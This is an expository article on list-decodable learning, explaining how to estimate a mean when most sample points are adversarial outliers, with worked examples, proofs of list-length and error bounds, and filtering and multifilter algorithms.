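# List-decodable learning: what can be learned when most of the data is corrupted

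## The setting: a sample in which genuine data are the minority

List-decodable learning is a part of robust statistics, the study of estimation when some of the data are wrong. Most of robust statistics assumes that the wrong data are a minority, usually a small one. In list-decodable learning, the genuine points may make up only a third of the sample, or a hundredth, and nobody knows which ones they are. No method can then guarantee a single correct answer, so the learner returns a short list of candidates and guarantees only that at least one is close to the truth.

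The genuine points, drawn from the distribution of interest, are called inliers. All the others are outliers, and the theory assumes nothing about them. The fraction of inliers is α. The most studied task is estimating the mean of a population whose members each have many measurements.

### How the sample comes about

The standard model has three steps.

1. Nature draws αn points independently from an unknown distribution D. The learner knows what kind of distribution D is (one whose spread stays under a known limit, say) but not its mean.
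2. An adversary looks at these points and then adds (1 − α)n points of its own, wherever it likes.
3. The learner receives all n points in no particular order and without labels, usually together with the value of α.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the learner holds 100 genuine points and 900 that the adversary chose after seeing the 100.

The adversary represents the worst case. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, give it unlimited computing power, so a guarantee that holds against it also holds when the corruption comes from broken sensors, careless raters or stray members of another population. The assumption that the learner knows α is harder to justify. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) notes that α is usually unknown when the data mix several groups, and uses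 a lower bound on it instead.

### Mean, spread and distance on ten points

For example, a sample might contain four genuine points, (1, 1), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 5). Averaging each coordinate gives their mean, (3, 3).

Variance measures spread as the average squared deviation from the mean. The first coordinates are 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3, so the deviations are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the squares are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and the variance is 2.5. The second coordinate also has variance 2.5. The variance along any other direction is the variance of the points' positions after each point is projected perpendicularly onto a line in that direction. These four points have variance 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal, so they form a cloud that stretches from lower left to upper right.

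Covariance measures that tilt. It is the average product of each point's two deviations, here (4 − 1 − 1 + 4)/4 = 1.5, which is positive because the two coordinates tend to rise together. The covariance matrix has the variances (2.5 and 2.5) on its diagonal and the covariance (1.5) off it, which is enough to compute the variance in any direction. Bounded covariance, the weakest assumption commonly used for mean estimation, requires the variance of the inliers to be at most σ² in every direction. The largest variance of these four points in any direction is 4, so they satisfy the assumption with σ = 2.

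The adversary now adds six points, all at (9, 11), so the sample has ten points and α = 0.4. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the outliers to the genuine mean is √(6² + 8²) = 10. The average of all ten points is (6.6, 7.8), which is 6 away from the genuine mean. The adversary could just as easily have made this error 6,000 by placing the outliers farther away. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that even a single outlier is enough to ruin an ordinary average. However, the outliers also increase the variance. Along the line towards them, the ten points have a variance of about 25.6, while the variance of the genuine points is at most 4 in any direction. Many of the algorithms in this field start from that kind of excess variance.

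A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, with about 68% of draws within one standard deviation σ of the mean and about 95% within 2σ. In d dimensions the standard case, written N(μ, I), has mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. Assuming a Gaussian is much stronger than assuming bounded covariance, because it makes large deviations extremely rare, and a learner can exploit this.

Outliers are harder to spot in high dimensions than in the plane, where anyone can see the clump at (9, 11). In d dimensions, a typical draw from N(μ, I) lies about √d from μ, which is 100 when d = 10,000. Suppose the adversary draws its points from a second Gaussian with the same covariance, centred 10 away from μ. Its points then lie about √10,100 ≈ 100.5 from μ, while the genuine points' distances vary by about 0.7. No outlier stands out by its distance from μ, yet at α = 0.4 the outliers together move the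 sample mean 6 units away from μ. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the key conceptual difficulty as outliers that cannot be identified individually but can still move the mean significantly. This is also why researchers want error bounds that do not grow with d.

### Adding points and replacing them

In the three steps above, the adversary only adds points, but a stronger adversary may also delete them. If it removes (1, 1) and (2, 4) from the four genuine points, the two remaining points are still genuine, but their mean is (4.5, 3.5), about 1.6 away from (3, 3), before any fake point is added. Much of the work on small amounts of corruption uses this stronger model. Diakonikolas and Kane call it "strong contamination" and define it as follows: all n points are first drawn from D, then the adversary inspects them and replaces a limited fraction with arbitrary points.

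The main theorems on list-decodable learning use the adding model. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) use it in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, the founding paper of the high-dimensional theory, and so do Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. More recently, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) use it in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, where they call a sample generated this way "α-pure".

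Whether the adversary can also delete genuine data probably doesn't matter much. Charikar and colleagues calculate that deletion would worsen their error bounds by at most a factor of 1/√α, which is 2 when a quarter of the data are genuine and 10 when a hundredth are. University of Washington's *Lecture 9* (2025) goes further, stating that allowing any reasonable form of deletion does not meaningfully change the achievable guarantees. That is plausible, because with so few inliers the learner already has to accept errors about as large as the shift that deletion can cause. Still, some applications need the harsher model, such as *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, which requires mean estimators that work even when the adversary replaces a small fraction of the inliers.

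A milder version goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in the 1960s. The adversary picks a noise distribution N without seeing the sample, and all n points are then drawn from the mixture αD + (1 − α)N, so roughly αn of them are genuine. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) defines the problem this way, which is the right choice for a paper about hardness because a task that is too hard against the mild adversary is also too hard against the others. For algorithms, a guarantee against the strongest adversary is the most impressive, because it also covers the weaker ones.

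When the outliers are a minority, a single accurate estimate is possible. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with outliers, the median's error is at most a constant times the fraction of outliers, 1 − α, as long as that fraction stays well below one half. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error that grows with √d. The Tukey median avoids this growth, but computing it is NP-hard in general, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. The first efficient algorithms with good guarantees in high dimensions date from 2016. According to Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, the best possible error is of order 1 − α for a Gaussian with variance 1 and of order σ√(1 − α) under bounded covariance, even with unlimited data. Charikar and colleagues' method needs only one candidate once α reaches 0.51.

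### Where genuine data can be the minority

The evidence that such samples occur in practice is uneven, and papers in the field tend to list applications without saying which ones anyone has observed.

The strongest example involves no dishonesty. Suppose a biologist has measurements from ten equally common species and cares about only one. For that purpose, 90% of the sample consists of outliers. Charikar and colleagues propose treating one group in a mixed population as the real data and the rest as fake, then asking how well one can learn that group without assuming anything about the others. This approach ignores the structure that the other groups usually have, but it performs close to the best efficient methods that use that structure, and it also tolerates truly corrupted data in the sample.

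At least one case of deliberate fakery on this scale is documented. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, took public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. The New York Attorney General later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported. That puts α at about 0.18. The case shows that a fake majority can happen, but because comments are neither ratings nor training data, it doesn't show whether these algorithms would have worked on such data.

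Fewer cases are documented in machine learning. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake examples in a training set, is a recognised danger, but Diakonikolas and Kane describe it as coming from a *small* fraction of fake data, so a poisoned majority is an extrapolation. Charikar and colleagues argue for studying it because the same budget may buy either a small dataset that somebody has checked or a much larger unchecked one, pooled from crowds or unreliable sensors, and it is useful to know what the larger one is good for at every level of quality. This is a good reason to want the theory, but it is not a documented case of a training set with a corrupted majority.

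Ratings from strangers are a similar case. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) offers crowdsourcing as an application because most respondents "could be unreliable or malicious", and *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* gives nearly the same reason. The argument rests on that possibility, which anyone who has read online reviews will find believable, but neither paper presents it as a measurement.

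### From error-correcting codes to statistics

The idea of returning a list comes from communication theory. Elias (1957), in *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*, considered a sender who encodes a message as a string of binary digits and a channel that flips each digit with some probability. An ordinary decoder outputs the single most likely message. Elias let the receiver list L messages and counted the transmission as a success if the true one was among them. In his example, there are four possible messages. The sender transmits message 2 as 011, and the channel flips the middle digit. The receiver gets 001 and lists messages 1, 2 and 3, which counts as a success because the list includes message 2.

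Elias wanted a cleaner mathematical account of error rates, and he assumed random noise. Later coding theory is closer to the problem of corrupted data because it considers an adversary who chooses which digits to alter. If the adversary can alter enough digits to leave the received string halfway between two valid codewords, no decoder can determine which one was sent, but a decoder allowed to return a list can return both.

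*A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2008) applied the idea to clustering, the task of sorting objects into groups. In its example, a user wants to sort documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and artificial intelligence into three groups. Merging the two sports fits the similarities between documents, and so does merging the two branches of computing. The data can't determine which grouping the user wants. The algorithm therefore proposes a small number of clusterings, at least one of which must have low error, and an expert chooses among them. The length of the list may depend on the number of groups and the permitted error, but not on the number of objects. The ambiguity comes from the user's intentions and has little to do with corruption.

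Charikar and colleagues credit that work with the list-decodable model but name two limits on its use for their own problem. Its guarantees tolerate only a small share of adversarial data, on the order of 1/k when there are k clusters, and the size of its lists typically grows exponentially with the dimension d. Their own result for means removes both limits. If the inliers have bounded covariance and n is at least d/α, an efficient algorithm returns a number of candidates proportional to 1/α, whatever the dimension, and one of them is close to the true mean. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) describes the work of Charikar and colleagues as the first study of mean estimation with a majority of outliers, although they cite earlier work by Hardt and Moitra (2013) that tolerated such majorities in a different problem, finding a subspace that contains the genuine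 points.

Learning can still work when most of the data is corrupted because outliers that resemble the inliers can bias the answer only a little. To bias it a lot, outliers have to look different, and then an algorithm can separate them into their own cluster.

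## Why a single answer is impossible and a short list is not

A learner can separate the outliers into their own cluster and still not know which cluster is genuine. Suppose half of a sample comes from a Gaussian on a line with mean 0, and the other half from a Gaussian with the same variance and mean 1,000. The two groups are easy to see, but either one could be the genuine data, with the other added by the adversary. Both cases produce the same distribution of data, so no calculation on the data can distinguish them.

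Any single answer lies at least 500 from one of the two means, and the adversary could have put the copy a million away. Charikar and colleagues use a shifted copy like this to explain why learning looks hopeless once α falls to one half. More data doesn't help because, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out, even a learner who knew the distribution of the sample exactly would not know which cluster was the right one.

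The example works only because both groups are large enough to be the genuine one. If α were 0.51, two separate groups of that size would need 102% of the points. When α is one half, the learner can't tell which group is genuine, but if it is allowed two answers, it can return 0 and 1,000, and one of them will be right whichever group is genuine.

### How long the list has to be

With a smaller α, the adversary can create more clusters that could pass for the genuine data. At α = 0.1, it can arrange the data into ten equally sized Gaussian clusters that differ only in their means, which are 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000. Any of the ten could be genuine. A candidate can be less than 500 away from at most one of these means, so a list of nine candidates misses at least one mean by 500 or more. The adversary can make this error as large as it likes by spacing the means further apart.

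University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025) states that no algorithm can achieve any finite error with fewer than ⌊1/α⌋ candidates (1/α rounded down). When 1/α is not a whole number, the adversary can put the leftover points anywhere. At α = 0.3, for instance, it builds three clusters of 30% each and scatters the last 10%.

If the genuine cluster is equally likely to be any of the ten, a list of nine candidates includes it with 90% probability, which is short of a 99% guarantee, and a list of five includes it only half the time. The list therefore needs about 1/α entries for any useful guarantee. This is true even though the inliers in this example are exactly Gaussian, in one dimension, with a known variance, and the learner may have unlimited data.

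### The guarantee

Charikar and colleagues define success with two numbers. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m candidates, at least one of which is within error ε of the truth. For a mean μ and candidates μ̂₁, …, μ̂ₘ, this says

min over j of ‖μ̂ⱼ − μ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance. Diakonikolas and colleagues ask for this to hold "with high probability", because nature may happen to draw an unrepresentative set of inliers. The definition promises nothing about the other candidates, and it gives the learner no way of knowing which one is good.

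A guarantee means little unless the list length m and the error are both small. A learner could return every data point as a candidate, but with a million points from a Gaussian sample in d = 10,000 dimensions, the list would have m = 1,000,000 candidates and the error would be about √d = 100. In a useful result, the list length depends only on α, and the error depends only on α and the scale σ of the inliers.

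The proof below shows that such a list exists, but not that a computer can find it quickly.

### Which means the data could support

The proof starts with unlimited data, so that the learner knows the distribution of the whole sample, inliers and outliers together. Let P(x) be its density at x, which measures how thickly the points lie there, and let g_μ(x) be the density of the Gaussian N(μ, I). Chen and colleagues call a mean μ α-consistent if

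P(x) ≥ α · g_μ(x) at every point x.

An α-consistent mean is one that could be the true mean. If P ≥ α · g_μ everywhere, subtracting α · g_μ from P leaves a non-negative remainder with total mass 1 − α, which the adversary could have produced. If the inequality fails somewhere, an α share of N(μ, I) would put more data there than the sample contains, so μ cannot be the true mean.

For example, if α = 0.25 and the sample is an equal mixture of four Gaussians on a line, with variance 1 and means 0, 20, 40 and 60, then all four means are consistent with the sample. The overall average, 30, is ruled out because a quarter share of a Gaussian with mean 30 would have density 0.1 at 30, where the sample's density is about 4 × 10⁻²³. The same test rules out practically every value except the four cluster means.

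The true mean is always consistent, so a list with an entry within ε of every consistent mean satisfies the guarantee. The learner also has no basis for ruling out any consistent mean. The length of the list therefore depends on how many consistent means can lie far apart from each other.

### The counting argument

The answer is at most about 4/α, if "far apart" means a distance of at least

s = 10 · √log(1/α),

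where log is the natural logarithm. Chen and colleagues give the following proof, which they extract from the work of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It assumes that α is at most one half.

Suppose, for contradiction, that there are 4/α consistent means μ₁, μ₂, … (rounding up if necessary), every two of them at least s apart. For each mean μᵢ, let Rᵢ be the set of points where g_μᵢ is larger than the density of any of the other Gaussians. Since all the Gaussians have identity covariance, Rᵢ is the set of points closer to μᵢ than to any other mean on the list, so these regions don't overlap.

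1. **Most of each Gaussian lies in its own region.** A draw from N(μᵢ, I) leaves Rᵢ only if it lands at least as close to some other mean μⱼ. To do that, it has to travel at least half the distance from μᵢ to μⱼ along the line between them. Its position along that line is an ordinary bell curve with variance 1, so the probability is at most e^(−(s/2)²/2) = α^12.5. There are fewer than 4/α other means, so the total probability of leaving is below 4α^11.5, which is at most 0.0014 when α ≤ 1/2. At least half of N(μᵢ, I) therefore lies in Rᵢ, with a great deal to spare.
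2. **Each region holds a fair share of the sample.** Because μᵢ is α-consistent, P is at least α · g_μᵢ throughout Rᵢ. The region must contain at least α/2 of the whole sample.
3. **The shares add up to too much.** The regions don't overlap, so together they hold at least (4/α) × (α/2) = 2. The whole sample has mass 1, which is a contradiction.

The printed version of this sketch uses the whole distance between the means in step 1 where it should use half, so it gets α^50 instead of α^12.5. The conclusion still holds because α^12.5 is far smaller than required.

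The learner starts with an empty list and keeps adding any consistent mean that is at least s away from every entry so far. By the counting argument, this must stop before the list reaches 4/α entries. When it stops, every consistent mean, including the true one, is within s of some entry.

At α = 0.25, the distance s is 10 × √1.386, or about 11.8, and 4/α is 16. In any number of dimensions, the theorem guarantees a list of at most 16 candidates, one of which is within 11.8 of the true mean. In 10,000 dimensions, this error is far smaller than the error of 100 from returning every data point.

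The proof would still work with a smaller limit or a smaller separation. At this separation, less than one part in a million of each Gaussian's mass lies outside its own region, so each region holds almost exactly a quarter of the sample. The true limit at α = 0.25 is therefore four well-separated means, which is 1/α. Alternatively, the learner can keep the limit of 16 and reduce the separation to about 3.7. Step 1 needs only half of each Gaussian to stay in its region, and that separation is enough even with 15 other means.

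### What the proof depends on

Step 1 relies on the inliers rarely lying far from their mean in any direction, on a scale the learner knows. Without some assumption of this kind, no short list exists. Suppose the whole sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000,000 and α = 0.25. If the inliers may have any distribution, they could be the points in any interval of length 250,000, so their mean could be anywhere from 125,000 to 875,000. Sixteen candidates can't cover that range with an error below about 23,000, and an adversary can increase the error by spreading the data over a wider interval.

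Step 2 works only if the learner's value of α is no larger than the true one. In the earlier example of ten clusters with a tenth of the data each, a learner that assumes α is 0.25 finds no consistent mean and returns an empty list. Guessing too low is much safer, because any mean consistent at 0.25 is also consistent at 0.1. A learner that assumes 0.1 therefore still covers the true mean, but the bound on the list's length rises from 16 to 40 and the distance s rises from 11.8 to 15.2.

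Without the separation, much of each Gaussian's mass could fall in the other Gaussians' regions. A region could then hold much less than α/2 of the sample, and the fractions need not add up to more than 1. The argument therefore doesn't limit the number of consistent means that are close together, and one sample may have an enormous number of them only a unit or two apart.

Finally, the learner has only a finite sample, which is a set of isolated points with no density to compare with g_μ. Chen and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the fraction of the sample in each region with a limited number of flat sides is at least α times the mass that N(μ, I) would put there, minus a small allowance for chance. With enough data, the true mean passes all of these tests with high probability. The counting works as before because every Rᵢ is a region of this kind.

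Diakonikolas and colleagues count points directly, and their version also applies to non-Gaussian distributions. Let u be a distance such that, in every direction, at most α/20 of the inlier distribution lies more than u from the mean. Call a location x plausible if the sample contains a group of at least αn points such that, in every direction, at most α/10 of the group lies more than u from x. Given a sample of order d/α³ points, the true mean is plausible with high probability.

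If two plausible locations are at least 2u apart, then every point, measured along the line between them, is at least u from one of the two. A point that belongs to both groups must therefore be an exception in one of them, so the groups share very few points. If 5/α plausible locations were all this far from each other, the overlaps would take up at most half of each group, and the groups together would contain at least 2.5n different points, but the sample has only n. So there are fewer than 5/α plausible locations that far apart, and a list built from them has error at most 2u.

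This turns a bound on the tails of the inliers into a bound on the error. Under bounded covariance, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the fraction of inliers beyond u by σ²/u², which leads to u = σ√(20/α). At α = 0.01, the error bound 2u is then about 89σ. For a Gaussian with the same α, u is about 3.5σ and the error bound is about 7σ. Thin tails account for most of what a learner gains from knowing that the inliers are Gaussian.

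A list of 4/α or 5/α entries is a few times longer than necessary. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a fast procedure that shortens a moderately long list to slightly more than 1/α entries. It discards candidates with too few points around them, then keeps only candidates that are far apart. This makes the error roughly three times as large.

### How close the best candidate can get

Much of the error of several σ is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove lower bounds on the error that match their upper bounds up to constant factors. The lower bounds hold for any algorithm, however slow, whose list length is at most polynomial in 1/α, meaning at most some fixed power such as (1/α)³. The table omits constant factors, so its figures show how the error grows as inliers become rarer, not the exact error at any one α.

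| Known about the inliers | Order of the best possible error | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | σ/√α | 10σ | 100σ |
| Bounded fourth moments | σ/α^(1/4) | 3.2σ | 10σ |
| Bounded sixth moments | σ/α^(1/6) | 2.2σ | 4.6σ |
| Gaussian, known covariance | σ√log(1/α) | 2.1σ | 3.0σ |

The t-th moment in a given direction is the average of the t-th power of the deviations from the mean, so the second moment is the variance. Higher moments give more weight to points far from the mean, so bounding them limits how heavy the tails can be. When the t-th moment is bounded for some even t, the best possible error is of order σ/α^(1/t).

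In all of the lower bounds, the adversary produces a single distribution that contains many possible inlier distributions, each with an α share and a different mean. The learner can't tell which one is real, so the list has to cover all of them.

In the construction for bounded covariance, the coordinates of each data point are independent, and each coordinate is +1/√(2α) with probability α, −1/√(2α) with probability α, and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1. The points whose first coordinate is positive make up an α fraction of the data. Their variance is at most 1 in every direction, and their mean lies 1/√(2α) from the origin along the first axis, so they could be the inliers. The points whose second coordinate is positive could also be the inliers, and so on for all d coordinates.

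At α = 0.02 with 1,000 dimensions, the nonzero values are ±5, and there are 1,000 possible means, each 5 from the origin and about 7.1 from each of the others. A candidate can be within 3.5 of only one of them, so any list with fewer than 500 entries misses more than half of the possible means by at least 3.5. A list containing only the origin does nearly as well, with an error of 5. Because the dimension d can be arbitrarily large, no list whose length depends only on α can guarantee an error below 3.5, even if it is exponentially long. Unlike the ten clusters on a line, this sample has no visible groups, and its variance is exactly 1 in every direction, so an algorithm that looks for excess variance finds nothing to remove.

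For Gaussians, the adversary has to hide many copies of N(μ, I), each with a different mean, under one density. The University of Washington proof starts by drawing half of the sample from N(0, I). Take α = 0.01 and a Gaussian whose mean is 1 unit from the origin along some axis. One hundredth of this Gaussian's density is at most half the density of N(0, I), except where the Gaussian's full density is more than 50 times that of N(0, I). That happens only more than 3.4 units past its mean along that axis, where about 0.03% of the Gaussian lies. Adding about three millionths of the sample in that tail is enough to make this mean consistent with the data.

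The other half of the sample has room for roughly 155,000 such additions, one for each axis in a space of that many dimensions. The resulting means are √2 apart, so any shorter list misses at least one by 0.7 or more. If the adversary puts the means 2 units from the origin, the tails take up more of the sample and only about 290 fit, but the means are 2.8 apart, so a list of 100 candidates misses at least one by 1.4 or more. In general, the means can sit at a small constant times √log(1/α) from the origin, and by making that constant small enough the adversary can fit in more of them than any given power of 1/α. They don't each need their own axis, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a dimension of some power of log(1/α) is enough. Still longer lists can achieve a smaller error, and the length they need depends on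 the accuracy wanted.

The lower bounds involving higher moments combine these constructions. In each coordinate, an α share of the data follows a Gaussian whose mean is at a distance of order 1/α^(1/t) from zero, and the adversary chooses the rest so that the first t moments of the whole match those of N(0, 1) exactly. If the small Gaussian were much farther out, its contribution to the t-th moment would be too large for the moments to match.

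As t increases, these rates approach the Gaussian one. The t-th moment of a standard Gaussian is at most t^(t/2), so the tail argument gives an error of order √t/α^(1/t). Setting t to about log(1/α) makes α^(−1/t) a constant and leaves an error of order √log(1/α). A learner can therefore approach the Gaussian rate with a moderate number of moments, although working with high moments in many dimensions takes a lot of computation.

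## Bounded variance: finding candidate means by filtering and splitting the data

The counting argument in the last section shows that a short list exists, but finding the list that way would mean examining every group of αn points. With 1,000 points and α = 0.1, there are about 10¹³⁹ such groups. Efficient algorithms avoid this search by working with variances, which are quick to compute even in thousands of dimensions. The algorithms below assume only that the inliers have bounded covariance and that the learner knows α and σ.

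### The variance certificate

Suppose a set of points has mean ν and variance at most λ in every direction, and at least an α fraction of the points are inliers. Then ν is within √(λ/α) of the inliers' mean. To prove this, let D be the distance between the two means, and measure each point's position along the line through them, with ν at zero.

1. Over the whole set, the squared positions average at most λ, because this average is the variance along the line.
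2. Over the inliers alone, they average at most λ/α. If they averaged more, the inliers' share would push the overall average above λ.
3. The inliers' average position is D, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so D² ≤ λ/α.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 2σ², the distance is at most √20 σ, or about 4.5σ, in any number of dimensions. In the ten-point example from the first section, the variance along the line towards the outliers was 25.6 and α was 0.4. The bound is then √(25.6/0.4) = 8, and the outliers moved the mean by 6.

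This bound is close to the best possible. The last section described a sample whose variance is exactly 1 in every direction, even though any of a thousand means could be the true one. At α = 0.02, the certificate guarantees that the overall mean is within 7.1 of the true mean, and the actual distance is 5.

A learner can compute the variance of a set without knowing which points are inliers, but it can't check whether the set contains enough inliers, because a tight cluster of outliers also has low variance. The algorithms therefore look for several low-variance sets and put the mean of each on the list.

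The certificate concerns the mean of the inliers in the sample, which differs slightly from the mean μ of their distribution. If that distribution has heavy tails, a few extreme inliers can also make the sample variance much larger than σ². Charikar and colleagues deal with both problems by proving that, if there are at least d inliers, at least half of them almost certainly form a group whose average squared deviation from μ is at most 24σ² in every direction. With 1,000 inliers, the chance of failure is below one in a million. The analysis can treat this group as the inliers and the remaining inliers as extra outliers, which changes the error by only a constant factor. These algorithms require n to be at least about d/α so that the sample contains enough inliers.

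*List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2021) describes a simple but slow way to turn the certificate into a list. Each point starts with weight 2/(αn), so the inliers have total weight 2 and the whole sample has 2/α. In each round, the learner takes one unit of the remaining weight, distributed over the points so that the largest variance in any direction is as small as possible. It adds the mean under these weights to the list, then removes the weight it took from the points. No weight is left after 2/α rounds, which is 20 rounds at α = 0.1.

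At least one of those 20 means must be within 10σ/√α of μ. In each round, the chosen points have small variance, because the learner could always have chosen the inliers instead. If the chosen points included many inliers, the certificate would imply that the chosen mean and the inlier mean were both close to the mean of the chosen inliers, and so to each other. A mean more than 10σ/√α from μ can therefore use at most α/2 = 0.05 units of the inliers' budget. If all 20 means were that far away, they would use at most 1 unit in total, but the learner has used all 2 units by the end.

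Choosing the weights is the difficult part because the mean changes with them. This makes the minimisation non-convex, so an algorithm that improves the weights step by step can get stuck at a poor solution.

### The first efficient algorithm

Charikar and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a convex program, a minimisation problem in which every local minimum is global and which standard solvers can handle in polynomial time.

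The ordinary mean is the single location θ that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. Charikar and colleagues instead give every data point xᵢ its own location θᵢ and solve

minimise Σ wᵢ‖xᵢ − θᵢ‖² + γ · trace(Y),

subject to every θᵢ lying inside an ellipsoid centred at the origin, whose shape is given by the matrix Y. The weights wᵢ all start at 1. The trace of Y is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, and γ controls how heavily the program penalises a large ellipsoid. Without the penalty, each θᵢ would simply equal xᵢ. With it, the locations move closer together, and an outlier can affect an inlier's location only by changing the shape of the ellipsoid.

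Suppose the true mean is known to lie in a ball of radius r, which is an ellipsoid with trace dr² in d dimensions. The algorithm accepts a solution only if its ellipsoid has trace at most 6r²/α. In 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, the trace falls from 10,000r² to at most 60r², so the ellipsoid can be as wide as the ball in at most 60 perpendicular directions. The adversary can no longer pull the solution a little way in thousands of directions at once.

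If the trace is too large, the algorithm looks for the points responsible. For each point, it finds the weighted average of the current locations that is closest to that point, with no location given a weight above 2/(αn), so that the average includes at least αn/2 locations. An inlier has many similar points around it, so replacing its location with this average usually increases its squared distance only slightly. For an isolated outlier, the average is far away and the squared distance rises sharply. The algorithm reduces each point's weight in proportion to this increase, sets the weight of the point with the largest increase to zero, and solves the program again.

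The procedure removes some inlier weight, but Charikar and colleagues prove that the fraction the inliers lose is at most half the fraction the whole sample loses. If the sample has lost 40% of its weight, the inliers have lost at most 20% of theirs. At least half of the inlier weight therefore survives, however many rounds the algorithm needs. A large cluster of outliers may also survive, because its members are similar to each other, and it then produces its own candidate mean.

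The first accepted solution is still rough because its error depends on the initial radius r. The squared distance from μ to the average of the inliers' locations is of order σr/√α. But most of the inliers' locations are close together, so the algorithm can group the locations into clusters and run again on each cluster with a smaller radius. Ignoring constants, at α = 0.1 an initial radius of 1,000σ leads to an error of about 56σ, and further runs reduce it to 13σ and then 6.5σ, approaching σ/√α ≈ 3.2σ. The final theorem gives an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α).

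This showed that the mean can be list-decoded efficiently in high dimensions, but the convex program is very large. With 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the locations alone account for 100 million unknowns, and the algorithm may have to solve the program again after removing a single point. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* calls the running time "impractically high" and replaces the program with repeated projections onto a line.

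### How the multifilter works

When outliers are a minority, a filter can remove them by finding the direction in which the data vary most and discarding points far from the median in that direction. This fails when most of the data are outliers, because the median may lie among the outliers and the far points may be the inliers.

A filter also has to be much more selective about which points it removes. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* points out that even removing two outliers for every inlier loses too many inliers. With 100 inliers among 1,000 points, removing 300 points at that rate would eliminate every inlier and leave 700 outliers.

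The multifilter deals with the first problem by keeping several versions of the dataset when it can't tell which one contains the inliers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced it for Gaussian data in 2017, and a 2020 paper on iterative multi-filtering extended it to distributions with bounded covariance. Every point starts with weight 1, and the algorithm applies the following steps to each version of the dataset.

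1. **Find a direction.** The algorithm finds the direction in which the weighted data have the largest variance, or one with at least half that variance, and projects every point onto it.
2. **Find the middle.** It cuts α/8 of the total weight from each end of the line. The remaining interval contains the inliers' mean or comes within a few σ of it, because each discarded end is too small to hold most of the inliers.
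3. **Accept or reduce.** It computes the variance of the points inside an interval with the same centre and twice the length. If this is at most a threshold of order σ²log²(2/α), the middle is compact. If the variance of the whole dataset is also below twice the threshold, the algorithm puts the weighted mean on the list and stops working on this version. Otherwise points far from the middle are causing the excess, and the algorithm reduces each point's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the interval found in step 2. The farthest point drops to zero.
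4. **Split.** If the middle itself is too spread out, the algorithm chooses a cut point c and a margin R. One new version keeps all points above c − R, and the other keeps all points below c + R. The points within R of c go into both.

Step 3 reduces weights gradually because the inliers may have heavy tails. If the inliers were Gaussian, a point 10σ from the mean would almost certainly be an outlier. Under bounded covariance, 1% of the inliers may be that far away, so deleting everything beyond a fixed distance could remove too many of them. Gradual reduction takes little weight from the inliers because their average squared distance from the interval is only of order σ². The average over the whole dataset is far larger, since the points outside the interval cause the excess variance.

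The overlap in step 4 protects the inliers in a similar way. If their mean is above c, the upper version contains every point within R of it, and if their mean is below c, the lower version does. By Chebyshev's inequality, that version loses at most a fraction 2σ²/R² of the inliers. The algorithm accepts a split only if each version drops at least a fraction 48σ²log₂(2/α)/R² of the total weight. The fraction of inliers lost is therefore at least 24 log₂(2/α) times smaller than the fraction of total weight dropped. At α = 0.1 this factor is about 104, so if that version drops 10% of the data, it loses at most about 0.1% of the inliers.

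Step 3 satisfies the same ratio. The proof adds up the losses along a sequence of choices that always follows the version of the dataset that keeps the inliers. At least three quarters of the inlier weight remains at the end. The final dataset has small variance and contains enough inliers for the certificate to apply. The algorithm cannot identify this sequence, so it follows all of the possible sequences.

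The algorithm always has an allowed step. If no acceptable cut exists, the fraction of the data more than a distance x from the median must fall roughly in proportion to 1/x². This keeps the variance of the middle below the threshold, so the algorithm would already have been in step 3. Because of these tails, the threshold also includes a squared logarithm, which makes the final error of order σ log(1/α)/√α, a factor of log(1/α) above the best possible order.

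### Why the number of versions stays small

Overlapping splits could, in principle, create an enormous number of versions. To prevent this, the algorithm requires every split to satisfy

(weight of the upper version)² + (weight of the lower version)² ≤ (weight before the split)².

A dataset of weight 1,000 may be split into two versions of weight 600, since 600² + 600² = 720,000 is less than 1,000² = 1,000,000, but not into versions of weight 800 and 700, whose squares add up to 1,130,000.

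The sum of squared weights over all current versions starts at n² and never increases. The algorithm discards any version with weight below αn/2, since such a version has lost too many inliers to be the right one. Each surviving version contributes at least (αn/2)² to the sum, so at most n²/(αn/2)² = 4/α² versions survive. Each produces at most one candidate, so there are at most 400 candidates when α = 0.1.

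To shorten the list, the algorithm keeps only candidates that are at least a fixed multiple of σ log(1/α)/√α apart. As in the last section, a counting argument limits their number to a constant multiple of 1/α, and the error grows by at most a constant factor.

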